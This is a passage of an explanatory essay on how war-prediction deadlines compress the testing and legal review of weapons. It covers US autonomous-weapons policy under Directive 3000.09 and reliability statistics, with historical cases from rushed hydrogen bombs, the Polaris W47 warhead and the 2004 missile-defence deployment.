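# How fixed deadlines for expected war speed up the fielding of autonomous weapons

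## How weapons are tested and reviewed, and where a deadline cuts in

Governments sometimes name a year by which they think war may come and order their weapons programmes to deliver before then. American officials did this with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. American and German officials do it now with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such a deadline can get a working weapon to troops who would otherwise have nothing. It can also take away time that testers and lawyers need to find out what the weapon will do. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no operator in a position to correct what they missed.

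### Three kinds of date

Public debate about these deadlines often confuses three kinds of date. A threat date is the year by which a government expects an enemy to attack, or to be able to. German officials have named 2029 for a Russian attack on NATO. A capability date is the date by which a force plans to be able to do something, and setting one is not a decision to do it. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command, which is to gather the American military's scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters, has until 1 October 2027 to reach "initial operational capability". A delivery date is the date by which a programme promises weapons to its own forces. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, launched the Replicator Initiative in August 2023, she promised thousands of cheap autonomous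 systems within 18 to 24 months, so by August 2025 at the latest.

A target date for China's military capabilities can become a delivery date for American weapons without anyone having predicted a war. One such target is 2027, the year that dominates American discussion of Taiwan. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* uses that year as a benchmark for getting American autonomous weapons ready, although its analysts think a blockade or invasion is more likely after 2027.

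Programme managers work to a delivery date, which puts the most pressure on testing because testing comes late. If the engines arrive four months behind schedule and the delivery date doesn't change, the programme has to recover those four months from the work that remains, which is mostly trials.

### From the maker's range to the troops

The example here is an imaginary loitering munition, a one-way attack drone that can circle while it looks for a target. It is attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it. Soldiers launch it towards enemy-held ground, where it searches for armoured vehicles with a camera and an image classifier (software trained on examples to recognise tanks) and dives on one. Because the enemy jams radio links, it has to be able to finish the attack without further human approval.

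Developmental testing comes first. The maker and the programme office check whether the drone meets its specification, including whether it flies the stated distance, whether its classifier can tell a tank from a tractor at the stated height, and whether it breaks off when it reaches the edge of its assigned area. The engineers largely choose the test conditions, and they fix the faults they find.

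In operational testing, ordinary troops use the drone in realistic combat conditions, with jamming, decoys and an opposing side trying to beat it. A drone that did well in the first kind of test can still do badly here. For example, a tired corporal may misread a screen that its designer finds easy to read, and draw the search area over the wrong village. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the Pentagon test office) oversees this stage and reports to Congress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025.

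Federal law bars a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational tests. This applies only to programmes above a cost threshold, and Congress exempted those on the rapid prototyping pathway, formally the "middle tier of acquisition", which lets programmes skip much of the ordinary process to move faster. A cheap drone can fall outside the law for either reason. The law also restricts only production, so it does not by itself stop a commander from using the early units.

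### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The article binds Germany and nearly every other NATO member. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

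American lawyers review new weapons anyway. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) trace the practice to 1974, three years before the protocol, and say it now rests on Directive 5000.01, the Pentagon's general policy on buying weapons. The reviewers ask whether troops could use the weapon lawfully. A lawyer can answer much of that question for a new rifle from a description of the bullet and the injuries it causes. For the drone, the answer depends largely on whether its operators can direct it at military targets and avoid hitting anything else, and so on how often the classifier makes mistakes and over what kinds of terrain.

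The lawyers who review a weapon need the testers' results. Wood and Hamilton observe that legal review, testing and the Pentagon's separate review of autonomy all "draw on the same underlying evidence". If a deadline halves the trials, the lawyers have less evidence to review, even if their own schedule isn't shortened.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out the separate review of autonomy. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

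The imaginary drone could fall on either side of that line. If a soldier picks out a particular column of tanks and the drone homes in on it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the soldier marks out an area and tells the drone to hit any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group. People still argue over the categories. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for updating the existing definitions, while *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

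An autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice unless it fits an exemption. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as an approver. Rapid prototyping does not avoid the second approval, because "fielding" covers any release for operational use, whatever the acquisition route. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so a unit may fly an autonomous drone in an exercise before it has the second approval.

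At the first approval, officials look mostly at design and plans. They must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The drone must complete its attack within the intended time and area, or stop or get an operator's input. The design must account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and must limit the chance and consequences of failure, including failure caused by tampering or hacking. The officials also need test plans, plans for meeting the department's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

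The second approval requires more than plans. Testers must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions, to a standard that fits the harm an unintended attack could cause. They must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour that turns up later. Operators need training and a control screen they can understand, with clear steps for switching functions off. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the use of the drone that could make it fail. The lawyers must also have finished their review.

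Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, under an operator's supervision and against objects rather than people
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again under supervision and against objects
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects

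A programme that is short of time can therefore lawfully avoid the senior review by shipping the drone without its autonomous mode. Adding the mode later, even through a software update, would require the review.

In a case of "urgent military need", any of the officials who approve weapons may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver clause does not define urgent need or set an expiry date, though a separate law of December 2024 requires a yearly report to Congress on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver one of the directive's "significant loopholes".

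The deputy secretary can waive the approvals and the checks that go with them. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing section, which requires rigorous developmental and operational testing whatever the acquisition pathway, or each military service's duty to have its weapons legally reviewed. On paper, a drone fielded under a waiver still has to go through both, but three senior officials no longer have to look at the results and agree that they are good enough. Because the directive sets no figure for "rigorous", a service in a hurry would then largely be judging its own work.

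Outsiders can't easily tell how often this has happened. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the department had not yet required the senior review for any weapon. The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or any that did had received a waiver. Four years later the Pentagon still would not say whether reviews had taken place, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

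The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the defense secretary 90 days from 5 June to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. In it, President Trump argues that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy" while rivals kept building, but he still calls for rigorous testing. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), his fears included friendly fire, the loss of access to bases after an accident on allied soil, and enemies deliberately provoking such accidents by manipulating weapons fielded too early.

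The 90 days ended on 3 September, and by early December no new text was publicly known. The Pentagon may have an unpublished one, but the 2023 version is the latest available to the public, and Wood and Hamilton were still using it in late September. Congress may still write its own rules, a possibility that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers.

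An official cannot set a statute aside unless the statute allows it. A policy is different, since the department that wrote it can make exceptions or rewrite it. Sorted that way, the steps look like this:

| Step | What it rests on | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Mainly Pentagon policy | The department |
| Operational testing of a major programme | Statute | Congress |
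| Operational testing of smaller or rapid programmes | Mainly Pentagon policy | The department |
| Legal review in states party to Additional Protocol I | Treaty | No official, while the state remains a party |
| Legal review in the United States | Pentagon policy | The department, though the law of war still binds it |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Pentagon policy | The deputy secretary, by waiver |

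The Pentagon controls nearly every safeguard for a cheap American drone on a fast pathway. Even when a plan needs Congress, a deadline can lead officials to seek another route. Vincent notes that a new combatant command requires legislation, but the memo with the October 2027 date includes a fallback. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

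### How many trials are enough

Suppose the drone has a true reliability R, the chance that it does the right thing on any one attack. The chance that it gets through n trials without a single failure is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A poor drone can get lucky over a short run. To claim reliability R with confidence C, testers need so many clean trials that a drone no better than R would get through them with a probability of at most 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

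n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 99% reliability at 90% confidence, that is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229.1, so the drone must fly 230 trials and fail none. One failure along the way pushes the number to 388. The last column below assumes a crew that manages five trials a day.

| Clean trials | Reliability shown, at 90% confidence | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 92.6% | 6 |
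| 100 | 97.7% | 20 |
| 230 | 99% | 46 |
| about 2,300 | 99.9% | about 460 |

If the delivery date leaves time for only 30 trials and the drone passes them all, it may be excellent, but the testers cannot rule out, at 90% confidence, that it fails about once in every 13 or 14 attacks. At that rate, a thousand launches would produce about 74 failures, compared with ten for a drone that is 99% reliable. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. A drone that drops harmlessly into a field wastes some money, but commanders expect to lose some drones. If a failure means hitting an ambulance, even 99% reliability looks poor.

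Good weapons can also fail a test set by this formula. A drone that is exactly 99% reliable has only about a one in ten chance of flying 230 trials without a failure. To pass nine times in ten, it would have to be about 99.95% reliable. Programme managers therefore have some reason to complain about demands for long runs without failure. But an attritable drone is cheap to test, and ten crews on ten ranges could finish 230 trials in a week. Simulation can add many more runs, though their value as evidence depends on how closely the simulator resembles the battlefield.

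All of this rests on assumptions that a rushed programme can easily break. The trials must be independent and have the same chance of success. Testers learn little more from ten flights in one afternoon, over the same field at the same parked tank, than from one or two. The test conditions must also match those of real use, whoever scores the trials must recognise a failure, and the drones delivered must be the same as those tested.

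When an enemy adapts, the conditions of use no longer match those of the test. Suppose the drone's true reliability is 99% against everything on the test range, and the enemy then builds a decoy that fools it half the time and uses the decoy in a fifth of all engagements. Reliability falls to about 89%. Ten thousand more trials without the decoy would not have revealed this weakness. The directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries" for this reason, but testers can only try the tricks they think of, and a short schedule leaves less time to think of them.

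Software updates also make old test results less reliable, because they change the weapon. Wood and Hamilton point out that a small change to the training data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, and that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, which covers software that plans and acts for commanders, not drones. They argue that a system that keeps memories between sessions is no longer the system the testers examined, even if nobody has declared a change.

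Some earlier trials still count after an update, since a new classifier does not change the engine, and engineers can rerun the old cases to see what changed. The directive takes roughly this approach. After a change, testers must confirm that the critical safety features have not degraded, and a change to how the system moves between its operating states may require repeating the operational test of the whole system. If the algorithms, missions or targets "substantially differ" from those already approved, the senior officials must review the weapon again. Someone has to decide whether a difference is substantial, and a close delivery date gives them a reason to decide that it is not.

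### Four ways to save time

A programme that cannot move its date can run these steps in parallel, shrink them, waive them, or move them until after fielding.

Running reviews and tests alongside development loses the least evidence, if the programme does it well. Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, to give advice when the firm wants it, so that review happens during development. They argue that if review starts only when the weapon is ready, reviewers find defects after engineers have built several more versions on top of them. The advisers would have no power to stop anything, so someone else would still need that power. Concurrency, the practice of producing or fielding a weapon while its development and testing continue, is a riskier form of the same idea. It works if testers find few problems, but by the time they find a bad sensor mount,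 the factory may already have shipped a thousand weapons with it.

Shrinking a test program means running fewer trials or testing in fewer conditions. This need not mislead anyone if the claims are narrowed to match. Thirty flights without a failure over open desert in daylight are some evidence of how a drone performs in those conditions. Richard and colleagues take a similar view of command software. They think broad claims about a whole system lack support, but narrower claims about a bounded set of missions can hold up once test methods mature. Problems arise when drones tested only over desert have already been stockpiled and the war turns out to be in a city.

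A waiver under Directive 3000.09 saves less time than it seems to, because the weapon must still undergo testing and legal review. The waiver saves the time senior officials would spend reading the evidence, and perhaps the time programme staff would spend improving it for them.

That leaves testing after fielding, which has serious defenders. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first large AI projects, lists "field to learn" among his priorities. Troops find faults that no test range would show. But Shanahan also wants proof, long before deployment, that a system works, and his rule for advanced AI weapons is "no first use in combat", so the learning should begin in exercises. Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence about software that changes in service can only come from service, so officials must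 keep renewing the decision to field it. They suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and naming an owner for any remaining risk. Any such scheme needs data from the field, and the imaginary drone supplies little. It destroys itself in the attack, often out of radio contact, and the record of how it interpreted its sensor data is usually lost.

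## Nuclear weapons rushed to meet predicted dates, 1950 to 1966

American officials fielded some nuclear weapons before they had finished testing them. In 1954 they put a hydrogen bomb into the stockpile two months before its first full-scale test. In 1960 they sent Polaris missiles to sea about three years ahead of the original plan, with an improvised safety device inside the warhead. Both decisions were linked to a predicted date, though the link is weaker for the hydrogen bomb than the timing suggests.

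### How 1954 became the year of danger

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In January 1950, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. State and Defense Department officials under Paul Nitze delivered it in April as *NSC 68* (1950), a secret paper that called for a large military build-up.

Nitze's group got their threat date by counting bombs. NSC 68 gives the intelligence agencies' estimate of how many fission bombs the Soviet Union could have built by the middle of each year:

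| Middle of | Estimated Soviet bombs |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 |
| 1951 | 25–40 |
| 1952 | 45–90 |
| 1953 | 70–135 |
| 1954 | 200 |

The agencies believed that Soviet forces already had more than enough aircraft to carry these bombs. Nobody had a proper estimate of how many would reach their targets, so NSC 68 used a planning figure of 40 to 60%. At 50%, a stockpile of 200 would put 100 atomic bombs on American targets, which NSC 68 judged "would seriously damage this country". It therefore called the day the Soviet stockpile would reach 200 the "critical date".

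The result depends heavily on that guess about accuracy. If 60% of the bombs had got through, the Soviet Union would have needed only 167 to land 100, and the critical date would have come before mid-1954. At 40% it would have needed 250, and the date would have come later. NSC 68 is less precise in its conclusions, which say a surprise attack would become possible "within the next four or five years". The calculation also left out whether Soviet leaders wanted a war. It estimated the year they would be able to do great damage, which readers could easily mistake for the year they would try.

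Chinese troops entered the Korean War in force in late 1950, and American officials began to fear that a general war could start at any time. Because of this fear, and not a new count of Soviet bombs, Truman approved NSC 68/4 on 14 December, which moved the target date for the military build-up from mid-1954 to mid-1952. Two days later he declared a national emergency. The services now had about eighteen months to reach force levels they had planned to reach in three and a half years. Factories could not keep up, and by early 1952 Truman was lengthening the schedule.

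Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, dropped the idea of preparing for a single year. In April he told reporters that anyone who based a defence on predicting the day of an attack was crazy, and in a radio address on 19 May he rejected building up to maximum strength for one theoretical date. He objected partly because forces that peaked in 1954 would start to go out of date in 1955, and the country would have to pay to replace them. He wanted a level of strength that Americans could afford to maintain for decades.

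The Soviet Union announced a thermonuclear test in August 1953, and by November a presidential directive had accelerated the American hydrogen bomb programme. The historian Chuck Hansen records in *A Hindenburg in the Bomb Bay* (1998) that the Air Force then raised the number of B-36 bombers it planned to convert for the new bombs from 43 to 108.

### The emergency capability bombs

The laboratories had been working on a crash version of the hydrogen bomb since 1952. The Information Research Division's *History of the Early Thermonuclear Weapons* (1967), an official account from Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts, explains what "emergency capability" meant. The engineers would make sure that a crewed aircraft could carry the bomb, but would leave out "gold-plated" engineering and tests of operational suitability, and would field the bomb without information on its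 reliability. Trained scientists and engineers would have to help assemble and use it. The history compares the bomb's condition to that of the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945.

It is unclear how much NSC 68's date drove this. The paper urged the government to stockpile hydrogen bombs if they proved feasible and useful, and in June 1952 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for bombs that would fit the delivery systems available in 1954. But the Information Research Division says the United States took the technical risk because it was in a race. If the Soviet Union got a deliverable hydrogen bomb first, the American lead would shrink and Soviet policy might change. In January 1950, before Nitze's group reported, Truman had also ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The bombs arrived in the predicted year of danger, but the United States would probably have built them at about the same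 time anyway, for fear of coming second.

There were very few of these weapons. The numbers below come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, and the test dates come from Hansen.

| Bomb | Number | In the stockpile, 1954 | First full-scale test | Measured yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TX-14 | 5 | February to October | 26 April 1954 | 6.9 megatons |
| TX-16 | 5 | January to April | None | None |
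| EC-17 | 5 | April to October | 27 March 1954 | 11 megatons |
| EC-24 | 10 | April to October | 5 May 1954 | 13.5 megatons |

That makes 25 bombs in all, but probably no more than 20 at once for most of the period, because the Atomic Energy Commission cancelled the TX-16 on 2 April. The sources disagree on some details. The Information Research Division says the EC-17 and EC-24 arrived in May and technicians had upgraded them all to regular production standard by November. Hansen describes a completed TX-16 prototype but does not mention any in the stockpile, so the Archive is the only source for the five listed here.

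The most serious safety omission was an in-flight insertion device, which pushed the separately carried nuclear core into place once the aircraft was clear of its base. With the core still separate, a crash on take-off might set off the explosives but would not cause a nuclear explosion. Neither the emergency bombs nor the first regular production model that replaced them had the device. Bombs with it entered the stockpile in March 1955, and technicians had converted the older ones by that September. Engineers had accepted the omission for an emergency, but it remained for almost a year after the emergency bombs were gone.

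Delivery was another problem, because every theoretical study that Sandia's historians cite found that neither of the available bombers could escape the explosion of a free-falling hydrogen bomb. The TX-14 therefore had a parachute 64 feet across to slow its fall. The EC-17 and EC-24 were free-fall bombs, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, and Sandia's parachute drops for that family began only in November 1954, when the emergency versions were leaving service. Sandia had calculated that a crew needed 120 seconds to get away. A dummy of the similar TX-16, dropped without a parachute from 39,500 feet, reached the ground in about 52 seconds. At 300 knots a bomber covers roughly 5 miles in that time, compared with more than 11 miles in 120 seconds. Strategic Air Command, which would have flown the missions, was convinced, according to Hansen, that its crews could escape from free-fall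 bombs too, but no crew ever had to try.

The Air Force owned ten hydraulic lifts strong enough to load the bombs into aircraft, and strikes would have had to start from Kirtland, a base in New Mexico. The TX-16 was even harder to handle because its liquid deuterium fuel had to stay close to absolute zero. The filled bomb gave off about 50 litres of explosive gas an hour, which the crew would have had to vent outside the aircraft.

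The programme did include a good deal of testing, and some of it led to design changes. Crews had dropped 49 test shapes of the TX-14 by March 1954. In Nevada in 1953, scientists fired the fission triggers of several designs inside mock-ups of the full weapons and found that their main trigger, the Racer, was not entirely reliable. They added a last-minute shot to try an alternative called the Cobra. It worked, and four of the five bombs that Los Alamos fired in the Pacific the next spring used it. The laboratory also kept working on the awkward liquid-fuelled TX-16 in case the solid-fuelled bombs failed.

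The bombs worked, but their designers had badly underestimated their yield. They had believed that only lithium-6 would contribute much as fuel, but the more common isotope, lithium-7, did too. On 1 March 1954 a test device called Shrimp, with a predicted yield of 6 megatons, exploded with 15. The TX-14, tested in April, yielded 6.9 megatons, against a best guess of 3 to 4 and a predicted maximum of 6. By then five TX-14s had been in the stockpile for about two months. A crew that dropped one in March would have had to escape a bigger explosion than they had been told to expect.

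Fielding the bombs before their full-scale test turned out well in this case. The bombs worked, and better ones replaced them within the year. It helped that there were so few and that the test was already scheduled when the first bombs were delivered. The officials who took the risk knew which steps they had skipped, because the 1952 definition listed them.

### The missile gap and the rush to 1960

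In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead between continents. The next year, American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States planned to have. Politicians and journalists called this predicted difference the missile gap. The worry was that Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on their runways before the United States had missiles of its own to retaliate with.

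The Navy had planned to have Polaris, a missile that a submerged submarine could launch, at sea in 1963. After Sputnik, the Pentagon moved the date up to 1960. To meet it, the Navy took an attack submarine already under construction, cut the hull in two and inserted a section holding 16 missiles. It also accepted a first missile with a range of 1,200 nautical miles instead of the 1,500 it wanted. Reducing this requirement was sensible because everyone knew about the shorter range and could plan patrol areas around it. The submarine, USS *George Washington*, left on its first patrol on 15 November 1960.

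The gap disappeared ten months later. A National Intelligence Estimate of 21 September 1961, informed by photographs from the first spy satellites, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers capable of firing on the United States and expected no marked increase in the following months. The June estimate had been 50 to 100. The Navy had therefore met a delivery date set in response to a threat that did not develop as soon as predicted.

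### The W47 and its safety device

The Livermore laboratory in California developed the W47, the warhead on Polaris. Like other hydrogen bombs, it had a fission trigger, or primary, in which high explosive squeezes a hollow shell of fissile metal until a chain reaction starts. The explosive is meant to go off at several points at once, but a fire or a dropped missile might set it off at just one. A warhead is "one-point safe" if this produces no significant nuclear yield. American guidelines set the limit at the equivalent of four pounds of explosive.

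The W47 was not one-point safe. In a safety test on 14 October 1958, its primary yielded about 100 tons, some 50,000 times the one-point safety threshold. The obvious remedy was to change the design and retest it, probably several times, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were about to stop nuclear testing while they negotiated a ban. The American moratorium lasted until September 1961.

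Livermore's designers therefore left the primary unchanged and had a wire folded into its hollow shell during manufacture. The wire contained boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons, so an accidental explosion could not start a large chain reaction while the wire was in place. A small motor pulled it out when the crew armed the warhead. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) point out in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* that such devices had already worked in other weapons, and write that the designers "had every confidence" in the W47.

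In storage, however, the mechanism corroded. The wire could become brittle, then break or jam halfway out, and a warhead with wire left inside it would not explode properly. Inspectors sampled stored warheads and found that the mechanism did not finish arming in many of them, and that the problem worsened as the warheads aged. No engineering fix for the mechanism was workable, so Livermore replaced the whole primary with a type known to be one-point safe and had to conduct a nuclear test to certify the new combination.

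The usual estimate is that 75% of the warheads would have failed, but people often repeat it without its conditions. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives that figure for the more powerful version, the Y2, in 1966, and says that repairs took until October 1967. It mentions "several severe reliability problems" but doesn't say how much of the 75% was due to the safety device. Other accounts give a range of 50 to 75% for the W47. Miller and colleagues, writing from the laboratory that designed the warhead, say only that "a large fraction" would have been duds. None of these sources says how many warheads the inspectors sampled, so the exact failure rate is uncertain, but probably half or more of the affected warheads would have failed at the worst point.

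The Navy did fire one Polaris with a live warhead. On 6 May 1962 the submarine USS *Ethan Allen* launched the missile over the Pacific, and its W47 warhead exploded at full yield. Critics noted that technicians had modified this warhead before the launch, so it may not have represented the rest. Even if it was typical, one success in one trial shows only that reliability is at least 10%, at 90% confidence, by the formula used earlier for the imaginary drone. The test also could not show how four more years of corrosion would affect the warheads.

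### Haste or the test ban?

Miller and colleagues write that the moratorium "prevented us from performing the necessary tests" and that the safety device was a substitute for them. They had a stake in this explanation, because they were trying to persuade Congress in 1987 not to restrict testing further. But other evidence partly supports them. Several Los Alamos weapons with no connection to the 1960 Polaris date, including a tactical bomb and the warhead of an anti-submarine rocket, also turned out to have one-point safety problems that took nuclear tests to fix. Of the 24 designs in the 1961 stockpile, four had faults that only further nuclear tests could resolve.

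The designers were left with a wire and a motor because of the delivery date as well as the test ban. If the Navy had kept to 1963, Livermore would have had more than a year after testing resumed to develop a safer primary before the first patrol. With the 1960 date but no ban, it could have tested in 1959. But nobody in 1958 knew that the moratorium would end within three years, and waiting for it to end could have meant waiting indefinitely.

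The moratorium banned only nuclear explosions, so engineers could still have tested for corrosion by leaving the arming mechanism in a hot, damp chamber for a year and then running the motor. Haste seems a more likely reason for the corrosion problem, although the public record does not show which ageing tests Livermore did or skipped. Many Y2 warheads were still faulty in 1966, more than four years after American testing resumed, which neither the moratorium nor the 1960 date explains and which looks more like the result of overconfidence in a weapon already in service.

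The W52, a warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile, is a clearer example of the same overconfidence. After two fatal explosions at Los Alamos in 1959, the laboratory switched the W52 to a safer explosive. During the testing moratorium, it could check the change only by calculation and non-nuclear experiments. When testing resumed in 1961, the scientists were so sure of the redesign that they didn't test it at once, and the W52 entered the stockpile in April 1962. When they later tested one, it produced only a fraction of its expected yield, too little for military use. They fixed the design within three months.

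Officials could also choose to stop for safety. After production of the B28 bomb had begun, analysis of test data raised doubts about its one-point safety, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive records a five-month halt. According to Miller and colleagues, Strategic Air Command suspended missions in Europe "at a time of high international tension". Unlike the W47, the B28 had a safer design that an earlier test had covered, so production could shift to it.

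Miller and colleagues also dispute that any of these weapons could have been "thoroughly tested". A typical warhead design gets fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime. Even ten successes in a row would show only that it was at least 79% reliable, at 90% confidence, so the statistics alone could not have justified commanders' trust in these weapons. That trust rested on an understanding of the physics, tests of parts, and inspections of stored warheads. Inspections found the W47's fault without a war, though too late to prevent it.

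### What the early patrols were worth

Defenders of the 1960 date can accept all of this and still think the Navy was right. A surprise attack could destroy bombers on their runways, but the Soviet Union had no good way of finding a submerged missile submarine. From November 1960, a Soviet leader considering a first strike had to assume that some American missiles would survive, and an American president had less reason to launch everything at the first doubtful radar warning. These benefits did not depend on a real missile gap. The Pentagon made its decision in 1957, before it had satellites that could count Soviet launchers. If the gap had been real, fielding the missiles three years late might have been far worse than fielding them early to meet a threat that did not exist.

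The Polaris force was small at first. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, said in 1960 that the war plans gave his command about 90% of the megatonnage to deliver, according to the Naval Submarine League's history of his attempt to bring Polaris under a single strategic command. But the argument for Polaris was that it would survive an attack, so a few submarines could matter more than their share of the megatonnage.

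The duds weaken this argument less than the 75% failure rate suggests. That figure is for the Y2 warhead in 1966, while the first patrols carried the earlier, less powerful Y1, for which there is no comparable number. Even if a submarine had carried 16 warheads that each had a 75% chance of failing, four would have worked on average. If the failures were independent, the chance that all 16 would fail was about 1%, leaving aside missile faults, and few governments would start a war on those odds. The failures were probably not independent, since warheads of the same age stored in the same conditions corrode together, so the chance of a whole load failing was higher.

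Deterrence also depended on what Soviet leaders believed, and there is no sign that they knew about the wire. It was more dangerous that American planners did not know the extent of the problem, because they were assigning missiles to specific targets on the assumption that nearly all the warheads would explode. If a president had ordered a limited strike with four Polaris missiles, only one warhead might have detonated.

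## The American missile shield fielded for 2004

On 17 December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to start fielding a defence against long-range missiles, with the first interceptors to begin operating in 2004. Six days earlier the main interceptor had failed a flight test, its third failure in eight attempts. Like the officials who hurried Polaris to sea, Bush's officials cited forecasts of enemy missiles, but those forecasts did not predict an attack in 2004 or any other year.

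### From fifteen years to five

The CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) judged that no country besides the declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states in that time. The analysts also expected to detect any such programme many years before deployment. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the analysts had stated their main judgment with complete certainty even though they admitted gaps in their intelligence.

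Congress also set up the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, known as the Rumsfeld Commission after its chairman, former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld. In July 1998 its nine members unanimously concluded that North Korea and Iran could "inflict major destruction on the U.S." within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. They warned that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

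The commissioners estimated a shorter time partly because they expected these countries to skip steps. A government that only wanted to threaten a city would not need many missiles, or American standards of accuracy, reliability and safety. It could also buy foreign help and hide its work. The 1995 analysts had called foreign assistance "a wild card", but the commissioners called it "a fact".

The five-year estimate was a useful warning to anyone who assumed that the United States would have plenty of notice, but it was a poor basis for a delivery date because the five years ran from a decision that nobody could date. If North Korea had made that decision in 1995, it might have had a missile by 2000, but it was also possible that it had not yet decided and the five years had not begun.

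A few weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1 rocket over Japan. It had a third stage that American analysts had not known about. The stage failed and the satellite did not reach orbit, but the launch made the commission's warning about surprise look right. Peters (1998), in *Incoming!*, quotes John Hamre, then deputy defense secretary, admitting that it had surprised the intelligence agencies.

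The next year, the analysts began dating a new threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment. According to the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), this made their projections a few years earlier. They made the change because a government could start making threats after a single successful test. But some analysts objected that so much attention to what countries "could" do gave too much credence to unlikely developments. Most analysts expected North Korea to test the larger Taepo Dong-2 before the end of 1999, unless it delayed for political reasons.

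North Korea instead stopped long-range tests that year, and in 2001 it extended the pause to 2003, provided talks with the United States continued. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat Through 2015* (2001), published a year before Bush's order, still said only that the Taepo Dong-2 "may be ready for flight-testing". The council now gave separate dates for when a country could test a missile and when it was likely to, and judged a test by the earlier date much less probable. It also thought a nuclear, chemical or biological attack on American soil was more likely to come by means other than a missile, probably from terrorists.

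The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* later called the commission "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". That criticism is fair of the forecast as many politicians understood it, with the five years beginning in 1998. It is harder to apply to what the commissioners wrote, because they counted the five years from an unknown decision, and such a forecast can hardly turn out wrong.

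### Hitting a warhead in space

Satellites detect the launch of an enemy missile, and radars then track it. A command system uses the tracks to work out where an interceptor could meet the warhead. The interceptor's booster rocket launches from its silo and releases a small "kill vehicle" above the atmosphere. The kill vehicle finds the warhead with its own sensor and steers into its path. It destroys the warhead by colliding with it, so a near miss or a hit on a decoy leaves the warhead intact.

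Before the late 1990s, American programmes had hit a target resembling a long-range missile's warhead in space only twice and had failed at least eight times, according to the Arms Control Association's *National Missile Defense Review Committee Report*, which reprints a 1999 review for the Pentagon.

### The "rush to failure"

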